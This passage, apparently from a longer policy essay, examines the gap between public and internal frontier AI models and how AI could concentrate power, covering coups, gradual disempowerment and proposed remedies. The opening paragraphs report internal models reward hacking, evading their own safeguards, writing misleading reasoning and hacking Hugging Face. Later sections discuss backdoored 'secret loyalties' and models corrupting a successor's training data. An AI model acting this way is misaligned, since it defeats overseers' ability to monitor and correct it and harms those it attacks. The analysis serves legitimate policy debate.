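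Other models may never be released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the more powerful models could be released safely. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Results made public suggest how strong these models are. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

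The safety worries come partly from reinforcement learning. As models trained this way get more capable, they also get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around their own safeguards. Researchers used to catch this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes leave this reasoning out or write a misleading version of it. In one serious incident, unreleased models had already hacked Hugging Face.

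Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply includes a date by which the public will have models as strong as the internal ones. The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are encouraging, but Anthropic thought then that it had safeguards good enough for release. The employees who spoke to Mills doubt that anyone has such safeguards for the newest models.

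Money can close only part of the gap between an ordinary user and the best AI in existence. A user can pay to move from the free tier to the best public model, but neither a student on the free plan nor a bank with billions to spend can buy access to the best internal model.

### Karpathy's four groups

In October 2026, Karpathy described these differences in a post on X that grouped people worldwide by how much of AI's ability they had seen. The Ukrainian news report *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the fullest account.

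| Group | Karpathy's estimate | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| People who have barely touched an LLM | About 6 billion | Almost nothing at first hand |
| Casual users of free services | 1 to 2 billion | A better search engine and some help with writing |
| Professionals who use the best public models for code, mathematics and other technical work | About 20 million | Agents that complete complex projects from a single request |
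| People with access to the strongest internal models | About 5,000 | Thousands of agents working together for weeks |

The numbers are Karpathy's rough estimates, as 凤凰网 points out, and his job at Anthropic probably put him in the smallest group. His larger estimates are plausible. Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of working-age people use generative AI comes to about a billion people, which is at the lower end of his range for casual users. His estimates of 20 million and 5,000 are much harder to check.

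Karpathy wrote that people with internal access see AI find unknown security flaws, carry out and defend against cyberattacks at machine speed, make scientific discoveries, and solve mathematical problems that might take the best specialists years. He thought people were already struggling to keep up with the results. Researchers were still analysing the attack on Hugging Face months later, and mathematicians had 722 manuscripts of new research to work through. He added that less than a year earlier he was still typing his own code character by character.

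Karpathy gave three explanations for the differences. The first was the size of the task, since a question with a one-paragraph answer doesn't need a powerful model, while a project of several weeks does. The second was that models improve fastest in digital fields where a computer can check the results and the work is worth a lot of money, as he had also argued in April. The third was access, because the free, paid and internal versions differ so much.

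Only the explanation about access concerns what people can buy or are allowed to use. The other two concern what they want done, and seem to explain most of the gap between the second group and the third. Faisal reported in December that ChatGPT had 100 million paying subscribers, five times Karpathy's estimate for the whole third group, so at least 80 million of them don't use it for the kind of work he meant. Many could also afford the $200 plan, but it would improve their emails very little. Karpathy said that executives and others who spend their days dealing with people often understand where AI is heading but feel no effect on their own work, and a lack of money can hardly explain that.

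His example of the two tutors looks weaker for the same reason. Explaining fractions to a child is closer to giving advice than to programming, and he said advice was among the uses where the best models had improved least. A family on a cheap plan may therefore lose little with such a tutor. It would lose more if the child wanted to build software or do original mathematics, because a computer can check each attempt and a richer family can pay for twenty attempts.

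## What the argument means for the concentration of power

The poorer child in Karpathy's example still gets a better tutor than she would have had in 2020. But if she is competing with the richer child for a university place, her chances depend on which of them improved more. Much power is relative in the same way, so wide access to LLMs could make almost everyone more capable and still concentrate power.

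### How wide access could spread power

If LLMs let people do without an expert, as Karpathy argued, organisations lose part of the advantage they get from being able to afford one. Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies the idea to politics in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. Stanley thinks LLMs could let reporters and citizens search more government and corporate records than they could ever read themselves.

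A simple formula that economists often use for contests, such as lawsuits and lobbying campaigns, shows when a tenant gains power over her landlord:

chance of winning = a / (a + b)

Suppose a tenant's chance of winning a dispute with her landlord is a/(a + b), where a is what she can bring to the dispute and b is what the landlord's side can. If a is 1 and b is 4, she wins 20% of the time. If an LLM triples what she can do and doesn't help the landlord's lawyer, her chance rises to 43%. But if the landlord's side also becomes four times as effective, her chance falls to 16%. She gains power only if her abilities grow by a larger factor than the landlord's.

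A language model will often help a tenant more than her landlord in a dispute over a single lease, but the landlord gains more when there are many disputes, as the firm did in the ten-task example. A company with thousands of flats can have AI agents draft a reply to every complaint and appeal every ruling it loses. Many other uses involve no opponent, and someone who uses a model to understand her diagnosis is better off whatever anyone else does.

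It also helps that no single institution controls large language models. Several companies compete for customers, so a user turned away by one can go to another. Karpathy pointed out that science fiction had led people to expect a secret government "megabrain" under the command of generals. Competition protects users less if the number of serious competitors shrinks, and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects two AI companies to control most of the world's computing power soon.

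### What the owner can do

George Orwell thought that weapons that are expensive and hard to make, such as tanks, favour despotism, while others, such as muskets, favour democracy. In 2022, LLMs looked very much like tanks to Stanley. By August 2025 he was more hopeful, because more companies could build good models and useful ones could run on a person's own computer.

In the worst case Stanley describes, a handful of companies control the models everyone uses. They could filter what people learn, in ways too subtle to detect, and keep a record of the questions people ask and the documents they upload. They could also refuse to serve someone, as credit card companies have blocked payments to journalists whom officials disliked. The companies could do all this with today's AI, as long as people came to depend on the service and had nowhere else to go.

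So far most users can switch to another owner's model, which limits what any one owner can impose on them. The ability to switch is no check on models that no company offers to the public.

### When rulers no longer need people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that seizing power has always taken the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the government running. Sometimes they refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle, and the three authors describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this:

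- A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The leaders of an AI project build a secret loyalty to themselves into their models, which pass the army's security tests and later turn on the government.
- A few insiders keep for themselves models that are better than any human at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and use them to gain power until they can take over.

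All three need AI well beyond what existed in 2025. Exclusive access matters most for Karpathy's argument because it depends on the gap between the public and the roughly 5,000 insiders he later described, and giving a billion people a good chatbot does not reduce that gap.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In their view, economies and states serve people reasonably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither can run without people's work. That dependence forces economies and states to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century.

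If AI then does most work better and more cheaply, competition would push companies and governments to use it, because those that held back would lose ground. Most income would no longer go to workers, so their choices as consumers would count for less. Governments would rely on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Automated police and armies would make it harder to protest, and they would have no people in them who might refuse an order. Companies that profit from these changes could use the money to lobby for more of them.

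Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people are richer than before but have less say over what happens. Redistribution would not necessarily fix this, because if the state paid everyone an income out of AI profits, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Their precedent is the rentier state, a country that relies on oil or similar revenue and can therefore ignore its taxpayers. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it does not make the outcome inevitable. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the scenario also assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has barely begun to replace workers, if the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed are right that it has had little effect on employment at their firms.

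### Whether slow adoption is a safeguard

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and restated it later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI changes society when people deploy it, and that several slow steps lie between a new capability and its effects. Companies have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. Each step gives institutions a chance to intervene.

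Some argue that access alone changes less than people think. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using one on any given day.

This is a good argument against a sudden upheaval across the whole economy. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already gradual. Slow adoption gives people more time to act, but the two sides disagree about whether anyone will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor see many points at which institutions can act, while Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who acts alone to lose out to competitors.

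Slow adoption offers even less protection against a coup. A plotter does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise, because adoption by one army might be enough. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan similarly concede that an attacker misusing AI can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy either, since they can use a new model in their own research straight away.

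The guide also concedes that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to this. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was suggesting laws to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

### Why the best models may stay inside

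Karpathy's comparison of LLMs with 1960s mainframes suggests that AI might eventually spread power to individuals, as computers did. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak (2026), who works on AI safety, doubts that this will happen by itself. He describes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted to take computing away from IBM and the military. They succeeded because computers became small and cheap enough for a home, which led to the Apple II. Frontier AI is moving the other way, towards larger data centres, because more computing power, data and electricity make better models.

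Barak concludes that people, institutions and legislators will have to choose decentralisation, even if that means losing some efficiency. He thinks a free society depends more on checks and balances than on good rulers, so he does not want even a well-meaning company or AI in charge. He also doubts that anyone who centralises power for safety will hand it back, and compares this with revolutions that ended in authoritarian rule.

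Karpathy contrasts computers and AI a little too sharply. Models of any given ability get smaller and cheaper over time, but whoever owns the largest data centres will still have better ones.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. One reason is that the same lead in time means a larger gap when progress is faster. At the pace METR measured, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.35 in task length. If the doubling time halved, it would amount to a factor of 1.8.

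Patel also expects the delay to lengthen, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance a company's research. Staff have to build safeguards, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model for tasks, such as making slides, that it doesn't need to design its successor. Each release may also anger workers who fear for their jobs, and then governments. The company may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models for a little longer.

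A leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness gives some support to this. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel cites the letter's estimate that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The letter also estimates that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

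AI companies still have a strong incentive to release their models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, noted that they earn back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. The plans for the data centres now under construction also depend on customers all over the world. A company that stopped releasing models would need investors willing to pay for training and data centres without that revenue. Patel thinks companies will eventually no longer need users, but the estimates in the letter don't show that this will happen soon.

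### Ninety days in public

Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would add the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. Patel argues that the rule would let the public and governments see what is coming, slow the race, and prevent an extreme concentration of power inside the leading company.

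One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get one to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the company cannot take back what that user has learned. Patel answers that a company with such weak safeguards should not let the model build its successor either, since that is more dangerous. He compares withholding a model but using it for that work to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. Monitoring that can't catch a model helping with a weapon can't be relied on to catch one secretly corrupting its successor's training data.

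Patel is right about monitoring, but he goes too far when he says that the problems of public release are only a subset of the problems of building a successor. A public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom are trying to misuse it, whereas a company's researchers are not trying to make a weapon. A model could therefore behave well in the laboratory and still be unsafe to release, and under Patel's rule the company could not use it for research. Some people would welcome that result. AdamYedidia, who would rather stop frontier development altogether, found the essay largely convincing, but doubted that a period of public use without incident would prove much about whether a model could safely be used to build its successor.

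Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should instead focus on making society harder to damage. They think restrictions delay the danger by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen orders better, and hospitals, schools and power companies could get help finding flaws in their software. Programs that find such flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them. But the two also admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, and that teenagers at one point took down major websites. A delay of a few months helps more if defenders use it to repair their systems.

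### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the terms for military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

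The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the appeals court's majority agreed. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

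The Pentagon's complaint resembles Stanley's. The Pentagon did not want to depend on a service whose owner could decide what it could be used for. An ordinary user with the same complaint can only switch to another company, but the government could punish the supplier.

Both sides have a case. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and it is uncomfortable for a private company to set limits on an elected government's army. But *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that armies used to contain people who could refuse orders, and that a developer's limits are one of the few things that could take the place of that refusal. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are usually sceptical of claims of extreme AI risks, list the designation among their worrying examples of government control over AI.

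### What each remedy would fix

An ordinary user may lack the best AI because she can't afford it (price) or because its owner won't let her use it (permission). Even if she can afford it and is allowed to use it, someone else may decide what the strongest systems do and whom they obey (control). The main proposals address different parts of this problem.

| Remedy | Price | Permission | Control |
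|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Lower, but heavy use still takes expensive hardware | Solved, for models some months behind | Users control their own copy; the strongest models stay where they are |
| Required public release | Unchanged | Solved, for models that help build their successors | Outsiders can at least see what insiders have |
| Public computing | Lower for those who get time on it | Depends on having a good open model to run | Some passes to the government |
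| Legal checks on owners and governments | Unchanged | Could forbid arbitrary refusals | The only direct remedy |

Open-weight models are the best answer to Stanley's worries, because nobody can filter, record or cut off a model that runs on the user's own machine. Governments and criminals get the same freedom. An army that objects to Anthropic's terms could run an open-weight model with no terms, so these models weaken a company's power to refuse requests, whether good or bad.

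Patel's rule would do the most about permission, but his wording leaves two gaps. A company could comply by releasing a model at a price that hardly anyone can pay. As long as it did not use a model to build the next one, it could also keep that model private indefinitely and use it for hacking or political strategy, as the insiders in *AI-Enabled Coups* might want to do.

Public computing means the state pays for data centres and gives time on them to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The United States began a small version for researchers in 2024, the National AI Research Resource pilot. Public computing would help a university far more than a tenant, who needs very little computation. It would also let the government decide who gets access, which the Pentagon dispute makes less attractive.

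Only legal checks constrain the people who control the strongest systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse by their own leaders, let auditors test models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to buy it for critical systems from more than one supplier. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan warns that defences against superintelligence can concentrate power in companies and governments. That is a fair objection to letting one agency decide who may have advanced AI, but it applies much less to audits and shared access, which reduce the power of whoever holds the most.

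These checks need courts and legislatures that can overrule a president or a chief executive, and they have to be in place before AI can replace the people who would enforce them.
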